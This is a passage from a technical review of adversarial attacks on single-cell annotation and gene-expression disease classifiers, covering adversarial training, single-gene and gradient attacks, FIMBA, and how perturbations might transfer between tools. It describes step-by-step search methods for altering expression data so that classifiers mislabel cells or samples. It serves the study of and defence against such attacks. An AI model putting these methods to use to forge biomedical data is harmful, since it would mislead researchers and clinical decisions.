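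| Data | Source of the test cells | Attack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Same dataset | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Mouse hippocampus | Same dataset | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Mouse pancreas | Same dataset | FGSM and PGD | Yes |
| Mouse lung | Independent dataset | FGSM | No |
| Human brain | Same dataset | FGSM | No |

Sadria and colleagues built a new classifier for each tissue, attacked each one separately and, in three cases, adversarially retrained it on data from the same source as the test cells. They did not apply a perturbation or an adversarially trained network from one dataset to another. Their results are good evidence that neural networks for cell annotation share a weakness and that adversarial training helps in more than one tissue. The lung classifier did label cells from a dataset it had not trained on, but the researchers gave it no defence, so the experiment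 cannot show whether protection carries over to a new dataset.

### Larger perturbations

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the correct label within a chosen distance of each training cell. The training doesn't enforce the label beyond that distance, so the boundary between two cell types may lie just past it.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares how three networks handle PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. One network had ordinary training, one was trained on perturbations of up to 0.1, and one on perturbations of up to 0.2. The ordinary network collapsed, the 0.1 network was moderately robust, and the 0.2 network stayed substantially robust even against larger perturbations. The study concludes that robustness does not transfer from one perturbation size to another.

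One response is to train on several perturbation sizes at once. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws a size at random for each training example, with extra weight on zero so the network still learns from unaltered images. With a weight of 4 on zero and 1 on each of four non-zero sizes, half the examples would be unaltered and each non-zero size would make up an eighth. The same scheme could work for cells, and the defence would then not depend on a single value chosen from a UMAP plot.

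### Changes to one gene instead of all of them

Protection against small changes to every gene may do nothing against a large change to one. It could even make that attack easier. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$ and a margin $m$ in favour of the correct label, the worst perturbation that moves each gene by at most $\epsilon$ leaves a margin of

$$m_{attacked} = m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

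Adversarial training therefore favours a classifier that achieves a large margin with a small total weight. The classifier can do this by relying on the few genes that differ most between the cell types and ignoring the many that differ only slightly.

Two classifiers might both give a B cell a margin of 3 over "monocyte". One uses 100 genes with a weight of 0.06 each, and each gene adds 0.03 to the margin. The other uses only two genes, a B-cell marker with a weight of 1 and a value of 3, and a monocyte marker with a weight of −1 and a value of 0.

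| Classifier | Original margin | Every gene moved by 0.6 | One gene moved by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak genes | 3 | −0.6 | 2.76 |
| Two strong markers | 3 | 1.8 | −1 |

Adversarial training with a limit of 0.6 would favour the two-marker classifier. An attacker can fool that classifier by raising the monocyte marker from 0 to 4 on the log scale, which is about 11 molecules in a cell with 2,000 counts.

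Sadria and colleagues' results suggest that their networks moved in this direction. They built 65 key genes into the simulated data and used six methods to identify the genes each network relied on. For most cell types, these methods found more of the key genes in the adversarially trained network. This result clearly serves their aim of making the network easier to interpret, but its effect on security is unclear. A forger would have to alter genes that matter to the cell's identity, but might need to alter fewer of them. Fievet and colleagues found single-gene changes that misled undefended classifiers, and running the same search on an adversarially trained one would settle the question.

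Image researchers already test for this kind of mismatch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares image classifiers on six datasets under perturbation types absent from their training. It sets separate limits on the largest change to any one input value (4/255), the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (2) and the sum of the absolute changes (75). It also tests the classifiers on common, non-adversarial disturbances.

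Random disturbances are a much weaker test than adversarial attacks. *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026) introduces OKR-CELL, which learns from cells paired with text descriptions. After its developers shuffled 30% of the expression values and of the cell–text pairs in the training data, the model still annotated cells well, and its annotation improved on some datasets. They suggest that it may not be very sensitive to expression values. But random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 2,000 genes, an attack moved the score by 4, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.09.

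Training on perturbed cells does not address attacks that leave the cell's expression values unchanged. For example, Vashagh and Vashagh change a cell's label by removing other cells from the dataset. Backdoors also need their own defences, such as *OmicsDefense*, which looks for poisoned cells in the training data.

### Stronger attacks of the same type

A classifier can resist a weak attack and fail against a stronger one, even when both use the same type and size of perturbation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, so failing against it shows that a classifier is not robust, but resisting it is only weak evidence of robustness. Some defences also make the gradient uninformative without removing the weakness. FGSM and PGD, which follow the gradient, then change the input in the wrong direction, and the classifier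 appears robust.

To guard against this, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests its image classifiers with AutoAttack at four perturbation sizes. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Such an attack would be especially useful for cell annotation because it also works on random forests.

Protection sometimes extends to attacks not used in training. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a small number of learned inputs to DiNOv2, a family of pretrained image networks, and trains them to resist PGD. Against AutoAttack, accuracy rose from 0.5% to 29.5% for the small network and from 1.8% to 60.1% for the large one. However, two of AutoAttack's four methods are improved forms of PGD, so it is only partly a new attack. The test also appears to use images perturbed against the original networks.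 If so, attacking the defended networks directly could lower these figures.

### New laboratories and fine-tuned models

A batch effect can remove a classifier's protection without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The classifier with two strong markers keeps a margin of 1.8 when an attacker moves every gene by 0.6. If a second laboratory's protocol captures less mRNA, the B-cell marker might have a value of 1 instead of 3. The margin before any attack would then be 1, and the classifier would still label the cell correctly, but the same attack would lower the margin to −0.2 and the cell would get the wrong label. The second laboratory would see good accuracy on its own cells and might assume that the classifier was still protected.

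Experiments on this are scarce even outside biology. The deepfake study that Mamede and colleagues cite found that adversarial training helped less reliably across datasets, which fits the example. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still calls robustness after fine-tuning an open challenge, and notes that nobody has fully evaluated it across varied attacks and data distributions.

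A laboratory may download a hardened single-cell foundation model and fine-tune it on its own cells. If those cells are unperturbed, nothing in the fine-tuning rewards the model for staying robust. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) studies how the robustness that image networks inherit from pretraining changes when they are fine-tuned on new data. Some of its new datasets cover a narrow part of what the network saw in pretraining, such as one with 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. The paper uses another, DomainNet, to test networks on a different kind of image from the one they were fine-tuned on. One comparable test for cells would be to fine-tune a broadly trained model on blood alone. Another would be to fine-tune it on data from one sequencing method and test it on data from a different method.

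Changing less of the model may preserve more of its protection. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers froze the first layers of a robust network and retrained only the last layer. This keeps the robust features the frozen layers have learned while adapting the network to the new task. Many laboratories already use foundation models similarly, training a small classifier on their embeddings. That classifier could introduce its own weaknesses, so it would also need testing.

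Sharing a hardened model could also help attackers. If cell-type classifiers behave like the image networks in *Defense That Attacks*, perturbations made on a public hardened model could transfer well to a laboratory's own classifier, even if the attacker has no access to it.

A direct test on cells would be fairly simple. A researcher could adversarially train a classifier on blood cells from one laboratory, freeze it, and compute new attacks on correctly labelled blood cells from a second laboratory. Running the same attacks on an ordinary classifier with the same design and training cells would show how much protection remained. Attacking held-out cells from the first laboratory would show how much protection was lost by changing datasets. The researcher could then fine-tune the adversarially trained classifier on the second laboratory's cells and attack it again.

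The perturbations in a robustness test should match what could go wrong in the intended use, as *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) argues for biomedical models generally. For cell annotation, these could be forged values for a few marker genes, or small changes across the whole file that still correspond to possible counts. *FIMBA* (2024), a study of attacks on genomics models, found no widely accepted practice of adversarial testing or training in that field. It recommends attacking a model before release to find the most vulnerable groups of samples, then protecting them with adversarial training or a separate detector.

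## Five annotation tools attacked on four datasets

Sadria and colleagues attacked classifiers through their gradients, so they had to rebuild SingleCellNet before attacking it. The attacks in adverSCarial need only a classifier's output, so Fievet and colleagues could run them on five kinds of annotation tool, with cells from four datasets. They misled all five, but the number of genes they had to change ranged from one to more than 2,000. They searched for new perturbations for each tool and dataset, so they did not test whether perturbations transfer.

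### The tools and the cells

Three of the five classifiers are published tools. *Fully-automated and ultra-fast cell-type identification using specific marker combinations* (Ianevski, Giri and Aittokallio, 2022) presents scType, which relies on a database of marker genes. For each cell, scType scores every cell type using genes that should be active in that type and genes that should not. It then gives each cluster the type that scores highest in most of its cells.

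CHETAH builds a tree of cell types from the reference dataset and sorts each new cell from the broadest branch downwards. According to *A Regularized Multi-Task Learning Approach for Cell Type Detection*, it classifies cells by correlation over genes that distinguish cell types. CHETAH can stop at a broad label when the evidence for a narrower one is weak, but it probably seldom did so here because Fievet and colleagues set its confidence threshold to 0.01.

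scAnnotatR, as Nguyen and Griss (2022) explain in *scAnnotatR*, trains a separate support vector machine to distinguish each cell type from all the others. It needs a list of genes to work with, and Fievet and colleagues supplied top-ranked genes from a comparison of every pair of clusters.

They built the other two classifiers themselves. scRF is a random forest of 500 decision trees, and scMLP is a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Both consider nearly every gene. Each split in a tree used a gene from a random set whose size was the square root of the total number of genes. In the blood data, this set had 117 genes, which implies a total of about 13,700.

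| Dataset | Cells | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PBMC3k | 2,700 | Blood of one healthy donor |
| KIDNEY10k | 10,790 | Fetal kidney tissue from six donors |
| AXILLA10k | 10,623 | Breast cancer metastasis in one patient's armpit lymph node |
| LIVER10k | 10,016 | Breast cancer metastasis in one patient's liver |

Fievet and colleagues trained the tools on half of each dataset and attacked cells from the other half. The reference and query cells therefore came from the same source, without the batch effects a laboratory would face when using someone else's reference. For the forest and the neural network, they cut the training half to 100 cells per type, so the neural network for blood was trained on only about 900 cells.

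### Finding one vulnerable gene among 20,000

All the attacks alter a whole cluster. The attacker submits an expression table and the name of a cluster, and the classifier returns a label for that cluster with a score.

Before searching, the attacker chooses how to change gene values. "Switching off" a gene replaces its value in every cell of the cluster with the gene's 1st percentile across the dataset, and "switching on" uses the 99th percentile. A milder option moves each value up by five deciles, so a cell at the 20th percentile for a gene goes to the 70th. The most extreme option inserts positive or negative values too large to be real measurements. The article gives their size as 100,000 times the largest value in the dataset. The software manual, Fievet and Hergalant's *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq classifier to adversarial attacks* (2025), gives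 it as 10,000 times the gene's own maximum.

Most entries in an expression table are zero, so switching a gene off usually means setting its expression to zero. The attack cannot switch on a gene that fewer than 1% of cells express, because that gene's 99th percentile is also zero.

At ten seconds per run, testing 20,000 genes one by one would take about 55 hours. The single-gene search is much faster:

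1. It divides the genes into 100 groups of 200.
2. It changes all 200 genes of one group in the target cluster and runs the classifier.
3. If the label stays the same, it drops the group and moves on to the next.
4. If the label changes, it splits the group in half and tests each half in the same way, until it reaches a single gene that changes the label by itself.

With one vulnerable gene in the dataset, this takes about 114 runs (100 for the groups and roughly 14 for the splitting) and less than 20 minutes. Each additional vulnerable gene requires further splitting, and each run takes longer on larger datasets. Searching for genes to switch off in scType took two hours on 1,627 malignant cells from the lymph node and found none. On 1,325 kidney epithelial cells, it took four hours and found two.

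The search could start by splitting all 20,000 genes in half, but Fievet and Hergalant warn that the effects of thousands of changes can cancel out. Even in a group of 200, one gene may push a B-cell cluster towards "monocyte" while another pushes it back. The label then stays the same and the search drops both genes. The search tests every gene it reports individually, so those genes do change the label, but it may miss others. A count of zero is therefore good evidence, but not proof, of resistance to single-gene changes.

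### Which tools a single gene can fool

The table gives the number of successful single-gene attacks on the blood cells. The totals cover nine cell types, so a gene that works against three of them counts three times.

| Classifier | Raised by five deciles | Switched fully on or off | Absurd values |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType | 7 | 185 | More than 1,500 |
| CHETAH | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 0 | 6 | 80 |
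| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0 | 0 | About 200,000 |

scType is vulnerable because a single marker can add a lot to the score of the wrong cell type. In an earlier survey of all the blood cells, switching a gene on misled scType in about 12 cases per cell type on average, but the range was from 0 to 40. Platelets resisted every attempt to switch a gene on or off. With absurd positive values, the numbers were much more even, between 144 and 158 for every cell type. A likely reason is that an enormous value for almost any marker of another type makes that type win, whichever cluster the attacker starts from.

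scAnnotatR also depends on a small selection of genes, but it learns how much each one should count. A gene outside the selection has no effect, however large its value, which helps explain why absurd values succeeded only 80 times.

The random forest resisted every attack because each split in a decision tree depends only on whether a gene's value is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, a value of 2 and a value of two million have the same effect. With 500 trees and thousands of genes, one gene also affects too few trees to change the overall vote.

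Fievet and colleagues explain CHETAH's resistance in the same way, since it also uses a tree. This seems less convincing because CHETAH's tree is a hierarchy of cell types, and at each branching it compares correlations over many genes, not one gene with a threshold. If it calculates those correlations from ranks, an absurdly large value counts only as the highest rank, which would better explain its resistance.

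The neural network multiplies each gene's value by learned weights. If a gene has a weight of 0.001, a normal value of 3 adds 0.003 to the sum, which is negligible among 13,700 genes, but a value of 500,000 adds 500 and overwhelms the other genes' contributions. The network therefore resisted every change within the normal range and failed almost completely outside it.

The figure of 200,000 mostly reflects the size of the change. If the network used the same 13,700 genes as the forest, about 81% of the roughly 247,000 combinations of gene, cell type and positive or negative value worked. Such attacks would probably also appear to transfer well. If a second network were equally fragile, an absurd value in a randomly chosen gene would fool it about 81% of the time, so a transfer rate of 81% would be no better than chance. A laboratory could catch these values with a simple range check.

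The tools differ in how many genes they use as well as in their algorithms, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. scType and scAnnotatR use selected genes and are fairly easy to fool by changing one, while the forest and the network base their decisions on thousands. A neural network trained on 20 marker genes might be just as easy to fool as scAnnotatR. Training all the tools on the same genes would show how much the algorithm matters.

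### How much can change before the label does

The max-change attack instead tries to alter as many genes as possible while keeping the original label. It starts by changing every gene in the cluster. If the label stays the same, the search ends. Otherwise, it splits the genes into two groups and tests each group. It keeps any group that leaves the label unchanged and splits the others further.

The search must also test the surviving groups together, because two changes that are harmless separately can alter the label in combination. When that happens, the search splits the newest group again. The genes left at the end are those the attacker cannot modify without risking a change to the label, and Fievet and colleagues call them the cluster's signature.

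scType's signature for naive B cells had only nine genes. When the researchers switched on 99.5% of the genes, scType still labelled the cluster as naive B cells. The signature for B cells in the test half had 27 genes, so scType does not have a fixed signature length.

When the researchers raised every gene by five deciles, the random forest still correctly labelled memory CD4 T cells in blood, endothelial cells in the lymph node and malignant cells in the liver, even though the altered cells no longer had a normal expression profile. Its resistance to single-gene changes is therefore partly a general insensitivity to change. This helps against an attacker who can alter only a few values, but it also means that the forest may give a confident label to badly corrupted data.

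In the kidney data, by contrast, the same change did alter the label when applied to enough genes. For 139 podocytes, a type of kidney cell, the forest's signature had 7,183 genes, though the true number may be lower because the researchers stopped splitting the genes at groups of 1,000 to save time. With genes switched fully on, CHETAH's signatures ranged from 941 genes for memory CD4 T cells to none for malignant liver cells. Every classifier had at least one cluster that kept its label even when all its genes changed.

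Signatures could also help predict transfer. If switching on all but nine genes leaves scType's label unchanged, then switching on only a few genes outside those nine will probably not change it either, even if doing so fools another tool. There is a small chance it would, because some changes in the full set may cancel each other out.

### Many small changes, one gene at a time

The third attack, cluster-based gradient descent or CGD, is the one that estimates the gradient by trial and error. It works through a list of genes, ranked by how strongly they differ between clusters, and does the following for each one:

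1. It raises the gene slightly in each cell and reruns the classifier.
2. It checks whether this brings the cluster's second most likely type closer to the most likely one.
3. If so, it keeps the gene raised. If the change made the attack harder, it lowers the gene instead. If nothing happened, it leaves the gene alone.
4. It stops as soon as the cluster's label switches to the second type.

For a gene with value $x$ in a particular cell, the new value is

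$$x' = \big(1 + \alpha\, s\, \operatorname{sign}(x)\big)\,x + \epsilon\, s$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack raises the gene and −1 if it lowers it. The parameter $\alpha$ changes the value in proportion to its size, and $\epsilon$ adds or subtracts a fixed amount. With both at 0.5, a value of 2 becomes either 3.5 or 0.5. With both at 10, it becomes 32 or −28. On the logarithmic scale in the earlier B cell example, no gene can exceed about 9.2, so the larger setting produces impossible data.

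The fixed amount matters because many values are zero, and multiplication leaves them at zero. With $\epsilon$ alone, CGD could fool all four classifiers the researchers tried it on. With $\alpha$ alone and up to 500 genes, it failed against the forest and the neural network. The researchers did not use CGD on CHETAH, probably because CGD needs a score for every cell type and CHETAH returns only the winning type's score.

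CGD may understate how vulnerable the forest is. For example, a tree might test whether a B-cell marker exceeds 1.5 in a cell where its value is 3. Raising the value doesn't change the tree's output, so CGD skips the marker, even though lowering the value to 1 would change the output. Testing both directions would fix this but would require more runs.

### The same clusters attacked through two tools

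Running CGD on scAnnotatR and the neural network with the same four clusters gives the most useful comparison for transfer. The table shows how many genes each attack changed and the wrong label it produced, with $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.5.

| Cluster | scAnnotatR | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells, blood (139 cells) | 10 genes, memory CD4 T cell | 151 genes, NK cell |
| Smooth muscle cells, lymph node (389 cells) | 17 genes, fibroblast | 2,121 genes, fibroblast |
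| Mesenchymal cells, kidney (2,559 cells) | 20 genes, kidney cell | 1,109 genes, kidney epithelial cell |
| Macrophages, liver (205 cells) | 28 genes, malignant cell | 1,806 genes, monocyte |

Attacking the neural network required changing between 15 and 125 times as many genes as attacking scAnnotatR. With $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ at 10, the number of changed genes for the network fell to 3, 43, 55 and 65, and the attack on blood cells took six seconds instead of four minutes.

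Fievet and colleagues conclude that the total amount of modification needed did not differ drastically. Their results for the neural network at different step sizes roughly support this. Counting only the fixed part of each step, changing an average of 1,297 genes by 0.5 adds up to about 650 per cell, and changing 42 genes by 10 adds up to 420. The comparison between tools supports the conclusion much less, because the neural network needed far more changes of the same size.

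The two tools gave the same wrong label for only one of the four clusters. CGD pushes a cluster towards the cell type the classifier ranks second, so the tools must have ranked the alternatives differently. Some of these disagreements are minor. The two wrong labels for the mesenchymal cells overlap, because a kidney epithelial cell is also a kidney cell. The disagreement about macrophages is more serious, because a researcher would draw very different conclusions from extra monocytes than from extra cancer cells.

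An attack can still transfer when two tools give the same perturbed cell different wrong labels. However, the different labels suggest that an attacker who needs a particular label cannot rely on the default attack. CGD has a setting for choosing the wrong label in advance, which would allow a fairer comparison.

Another experiment suggests which direction of transfer is more likely. The researchers ran CGD on one cluster of blood monocytes with all four classifiers, setting $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ to 1.

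| Classifier | Genes tested | Genes changed |
|---|---|---|
| scType | 18 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 23 | 9 |
| Neural network | 296 | 296 |
| Random forest | 374 | 290 |

If all four attacks followed the same ranking of genes, the attack on the neural network changed every gene that the attacks on scType and scAnnotatR changed. It may have moved some of them in the opposite direction, but the monocytes altered for the network could plausibly fool scAnnotatR too. Monocytes altered for scAnnotatR are unlikely to fool the network, because nine genes are only 3% of the number the network needed. These predictions are inferred from the gene counts, and the researchers would have to run each classifier on the cells altered for the other to test them.

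CGD stops as soon as the label changes, which probably hinders transfer, since Demontis and colleagues found that going further past the boundary helps. The package has an option to continue through the whole gene list after the label changes, which might produce perturbations that transfer better.

Fievet and colleagues used a similar extended version to see how accuracy declines. When they tested 500 genes with $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both set to 1, scAnnotatR's performance fell significantly. The forest's performance changed little, even with 4,000 genes tested and both parameters set to 10. The attack damaged the classifiers most when the researchers accepted only high-probability labels, so a laboratory that rejects uncertain cells might lose many attacked cells instead of mislabelling them.

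Even so, Fievet and colleagues report in a conference summary of the work that all five classifiers failed when the perturbation was of the right kind or strong enough.

### Four genes that fooled four tools

Fievet and colleagues picked out one gene for each of the four tools that a single gene could fool, and compared the activity of three of these genes between the correct cell type and the wrong one.

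| Tool | Gene | Correct label | Wrong label | Does the gene's activity differ between the two types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scType | *ICAM1*, switched on | B cell | Endothelial cell | Not reported |
| scAnnotatR | *RPS27*, switched off | Naive CD4 T cell | Memory CD4 T cell | Yes |
| CHETAH | *ACTB* | Memory CD4 T cell | Naive CD4 T cell | Yes |
| Neural network | *CAMKK2* | CD8 T cell | Monocyte | No significant difference |

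The attacks were on different cell types, so one would expect a different gene in each row even if all the tools had the same weaknesses. The differences are therefore not evidence that each tool has its own weak genes. To compare the tools, the researchers would have to list the genes that fool each one on the same cluster and count how many the lists share.

The last column offers a better hint about transfer. *RPS27* and *ACTB* do differ in expression between naive and memory T cells, so other classifiers trained to separate these types may have learned to use them. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations transfer when they exploit patterns that many models learn. The classifier is also less at fault in these two attacks, because the altered gene is real evidence for the wrong label, although one gene shouldn't outweigh all the rest.

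The *CAMKK2* attack looks more specific to one network. No change within a gene's normal range fooled the neural network on blood cells, so this attack probably used an absurd value. If the network takes 13,700 genes, its first layer has about 1.75 million weights, which it learned from roughly 900 cells. Many of those weights may have stayed close to their random starting values. A second network with different starting values might then give a different wrong label when *CAMKK2* is set to an absurd value, or might not be fooled.

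### Turning the repeated attacks into a transfer test

The article's main text does not report testing cells altered for one tool on another. Fievet and colleagues list the supplement's contents as an overall vulnerability analysis, computing times, gene signatures and examples of how to prepare data and classifiers, but do not mention a transfer test. The package tutorial by Fievet, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq classifiers to adversarial attacks*, links to three notebooks in the article's code repository, each covering one attack on one classifier. The supplement or repository could still contain a cross-tool check, but Fievet and colleagues draw no conclusions from one in the article.

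In a guide to the package's overview functions, Fievet suggests using them to see which of two classifiers is more vulnerable. This means running a separate search on each and comparing the number of vulnerable genes. The counts don't show whether the classifiers are vulnerable to changes in the same genes, since two tools with six vulnerable genes each might share all six or none.

Testing transfer directly would take little extra work. Fievet and Hergalant document a function that applies a chosen change to chosen genes in a cluster and returns a classifier's label. With it, a researcher could take the 185 on-or-off changes that fooled scType and try each one on the other four classifiers. These 740 runs would take about two hours at ten seconds each. Another 740 runs with randomly chosen genes of similar activity would give the baseline.

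The researcher would need to make each change before the tools' processing diverges, so that all five receive the same altered cells. The tools also have different sets of possible labels. scType can label a blood cell as endothelial because its marker database includes that type, but the forest and the neural network can only assign types found in the blood dataset. If success required the same wrong label from every tool, the *ICAM1* attack would therefore fail on both, even if it changed their predictions. Counting any wrong label as a success would avoid this problem.

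One published result offers limited evidence of transfer between datasets. Switching on *ICAM1* changed the predicted label of B cells to endothelial cells in both the full blood dataset and the test half. But the test half is part of the full dataset, with the same donor and many of the same cells, so this mainly shows that the result is repeatable.

scType would suit a proper test on a second donor's cells, because laboratories that use its standard marker database have essentially the same classifier.

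The two metastasis datasets would suit a test of whether an attack on a trained classifier transfers between datasets. They come from the same research project, and both contain smooth muscle cells, macrophages and malignant cells. One could take the 28 gene changes that made scAnnotatR label liver macrophages as malignant, apply them to lymph-node macrophages that the liver-trained classifier labels correctly, and run that classifier on the altered cells.

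## Attacks on disease and tissue classifiers built from gene expression

Some classifiers take the same kind of expression table as a cell-annotation tool but predict whether a sample is diseased or which tissue it came from. Two studies attacked such classifiers, in some cases with very high success, but neither tested its altered samples on a second model.

In *FIMBA* (Feature Importance Black-Box Attack), Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi attacked five types of model on two datasets. The first has 18,673 samples of tumour and normal tissue from three public collections: The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), TARGET (childhood cancers) and GTEx (healthy tissue). The models used 2,881 genes to tell tumours from normal tissue. These are bulk samples, each of which averages the expression of many cells, although Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi describe both datasets as single-cell. *A comparative analysis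 of gene expression profiling* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2024) describes the same collections as bulk data.

The second dataset is single-cell, with 2,000 genes measured in each of 50,000 lung cells from 19 people who died of COVID-19 and seven controls. The models had to predict whether a cell of any type came from someone with COVID-19. A classifier can do well at this by recognising the donor or the batch, especially if cells from the same donor are in both the training and the test set, and the article mentions no step to prevent that. The data also included labels for 19 cell types, so the researchers could have attacked cell annotation on the same cells, but they attacked only disease prediction.

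Two of the models, a random forest and XGBoost, consist of decision trees. The other three are neural networks designed for images: a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. To use them, the researchers folded each list of gene values into a nearly square grid, in which neighbouring genes may be unrelated.

### Moving a sample towards an existing error

The attack first ranks genes by their influence on the prediction, using a method called SHAP. The standard formula for the importance of gene $j$ is

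$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $m$ genes and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it has only the values of the genes in $S$. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which one could reveal the genes to the model. Suppose a model gives a 0.5 probability of cancer with no genes, 0.6 with gene A, 0.7 with gene B and 0.9 with both. Gene A adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.15. Gene B's is 0.25, so the attack would change gene B first.

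The attack then uses a sample that the model already misclassifies. To make a healthy sample look cancerous, it finds the nearest false positive, which is a healthy sample that the model classifies as cancerous, and moves the top-ranked genes almost all the way to that sample's values. For example, if a gene has a scaled value of −0.8 in the original sample and 0.1 in the false positive, moving it eight-ninths of the way brings it to 0.

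This choice of target partly avoids the problem of forgery. Every borrowed value comes from a sample that really is healthy, so "healthy" is still a defensible label for the result. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also tried correctly classified samples of the opposite class as targets, which worked particularly well against XGBoost. A healthy sample then takes on values from a real tumour, so it is harder to say the classifier is wrong.

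### Hundreds of genes

Changing any single gene did little damage, unlike the single-gene attacks on scType. The researchers changed increasing numbers of genes in 1,000 samples, and the damage grew rapidly after about 400 genes. The neural networks' accuracy kept falling, while the tree-based models' accuracy levelled off at 500–600 genes on the cancer data and 800–1,250 on the COVID-19 data.

One possible reason for the plateau is that tree-based models ignore most genes. Bontonou and colleagues trained XGBoost on almost the same cancer task, and their model used only 528 of 14,368 genes. Once an attack has changed every gene that such a model uses, changing more genes makes no difference.

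The plateau begins at 17–21% of the genes in the cancer data and 40–63% in the COVID-19 data, so the perturbations are not small. If the attack changed every gene to its value in the misclassified sample, the altered sample would be an exact copy of that sample, and the classifier would only repeat an error it had already made.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also changed randomly chosen genes to random values between −1 and 1, the full range of the scaled data. Performance again fell sharply, even for the tree-based models, which had resisted the targeted attack better than the neural networks. An unexpressed gene has a scaled value of −1, so a random value raises it, on average, halfway to the highest level in the dataset. Hundreds of such changes would cross many of the trees' thresholds. Any transfer test that changes this many genes would therefore need random changes as a baseline.

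### Gradient attacks and black-box attacks

The researchers ran four established attacks for comparison: FGSM, Auto-PGD, ZOO and the pixel attack. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the model's output, and the pixel attack searches for a few inputs to change. The table shows each model's percent accuracy after each attack. FGSM and Auto-PGD don't work on the trees.

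| Attack | Data | Random forest | XGBoost | ResNet | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cancer | – | – | 8.1 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| FGSM | COVID-19 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Auto-PGD | Cancer | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.1 |
| Auto-PGD | COVID-19 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| ZOO | Cancer | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| ZOO | COVID-19 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 91.6 | 78.2 | 88.9 |
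| Pixel attack | Cancer | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Pixel attack | COVID-19 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 90.2 | 96.8 |

The gradient attacks nearly destroyed the neural networks' accuracy, although they could move every gene by up to a quarter of its range. The two black-box attacks left accuracy above 90% in 18 of 20 cases, which reflects weak attacks more than robust models. The convolutional network kept 99.2% accuracy on the cancer data under ZOO but only 0.1% under FGSM, so it was easy to fool and ZOO failed to find changes that would fool it. The researchers had also modified some of the attacks to make them faster. ZOO has a more basic problem against trees, because a small change usually crosses no threshold and the estimated gradient is therefore zero.

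Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi conclude that their attack does more damage than the other black-box attacks. It probably does, but it changes hundreds of genes by large amounts, so the comparison doesn't show that it would still do more damage if all the attacks changed the data by the same amount.

### What the similarity score measures

To judge whether a laboratory would notice the attack, the researchers joined all the samples into one long signal and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different frequencies. They compared images of the frequency spectrum before and after the attack, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their attack scored about 0.9 on the cancer data and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the COVID-19 data. The random attack never scored much above 0.04.

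The score does show that borrowing values from real samples disturbs the data far less than inserting random ones. It is much weaker evidence that the attack is undetectable:

- It pools the whole dataset, so a single altered patient would hardly affect it. Among false negatives alone, similarity fell to 0.35 for XGBoost on the cancer data and about 0.1 for the random forest on the COVID-19 data.
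- It needs the original data for comparison, which a laboratory that receives an altered file wouldn't have.
- The spectrum depends on the order of the genes in the table, which is arbitrary. In an image, neighbouring pixels really are neighbours.
- It does not test whether genes that normally rise and fall together still do. A sample with 500 genes from one patient and 2,381 from another might break many of these relationships.

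On the cancer data, Auto-PGD also scored high, between 0.96 and 0.99, and did far more damage to the neural networks than ZOO or the pixel attack. The new attack had a clear advantage over Auto-PGD only on the COVID-19 data, where Auto-PGD scored 0.68.

### What the attacker needs, and whether the result would transfer

The attack is black-box in that it never uses the model's parameters, but it still needs samples resembling the target's data, the model's output for many altered versions of them, and a way to find the model's errors. Ten samples were enough for a good gene ranking, but ranking 2,000 genes on them takes about 20,000 model runs, even if SHAP tries only one order of genes per sample. An attacker could easily do this with a downloaded tool, but that many runs would be conspicuous on somebody else's server. The researchers suggest that a generative model could supply synthetic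 samples where data is scarce, but they trained theirs on the same two datasets.

Ranking genes using ten samples worked about as well on the whole dataset as ranking them separately for each sample. The choice of genes therefore carried over to new samples from the same dataset when the classifier was also the same. The new expression values didn't carry over, because the attack took them from a different misclassified neighbour each time.

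Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi did not report testing one model's rankings or altered samples on another. They seem to have expected differences, since they write that "each model has a different understanding of the data". The test would have been easy because all five models used the same genes, scaling and training samples, so each dataset offered 20 pairs of source and target classifiers.

The altered samples would probably transfer better between models that make the same mistakes. Suppose the random forest has 100 false positives and the convolutional network also misclassifies 30 of them. An altered sample that completely copied a false positive would fool the network only if it copied one of those 30. One that completely copied a correctly classified tumour would fool almost any accurate model, but only because its expression profile would be that of a tumour.

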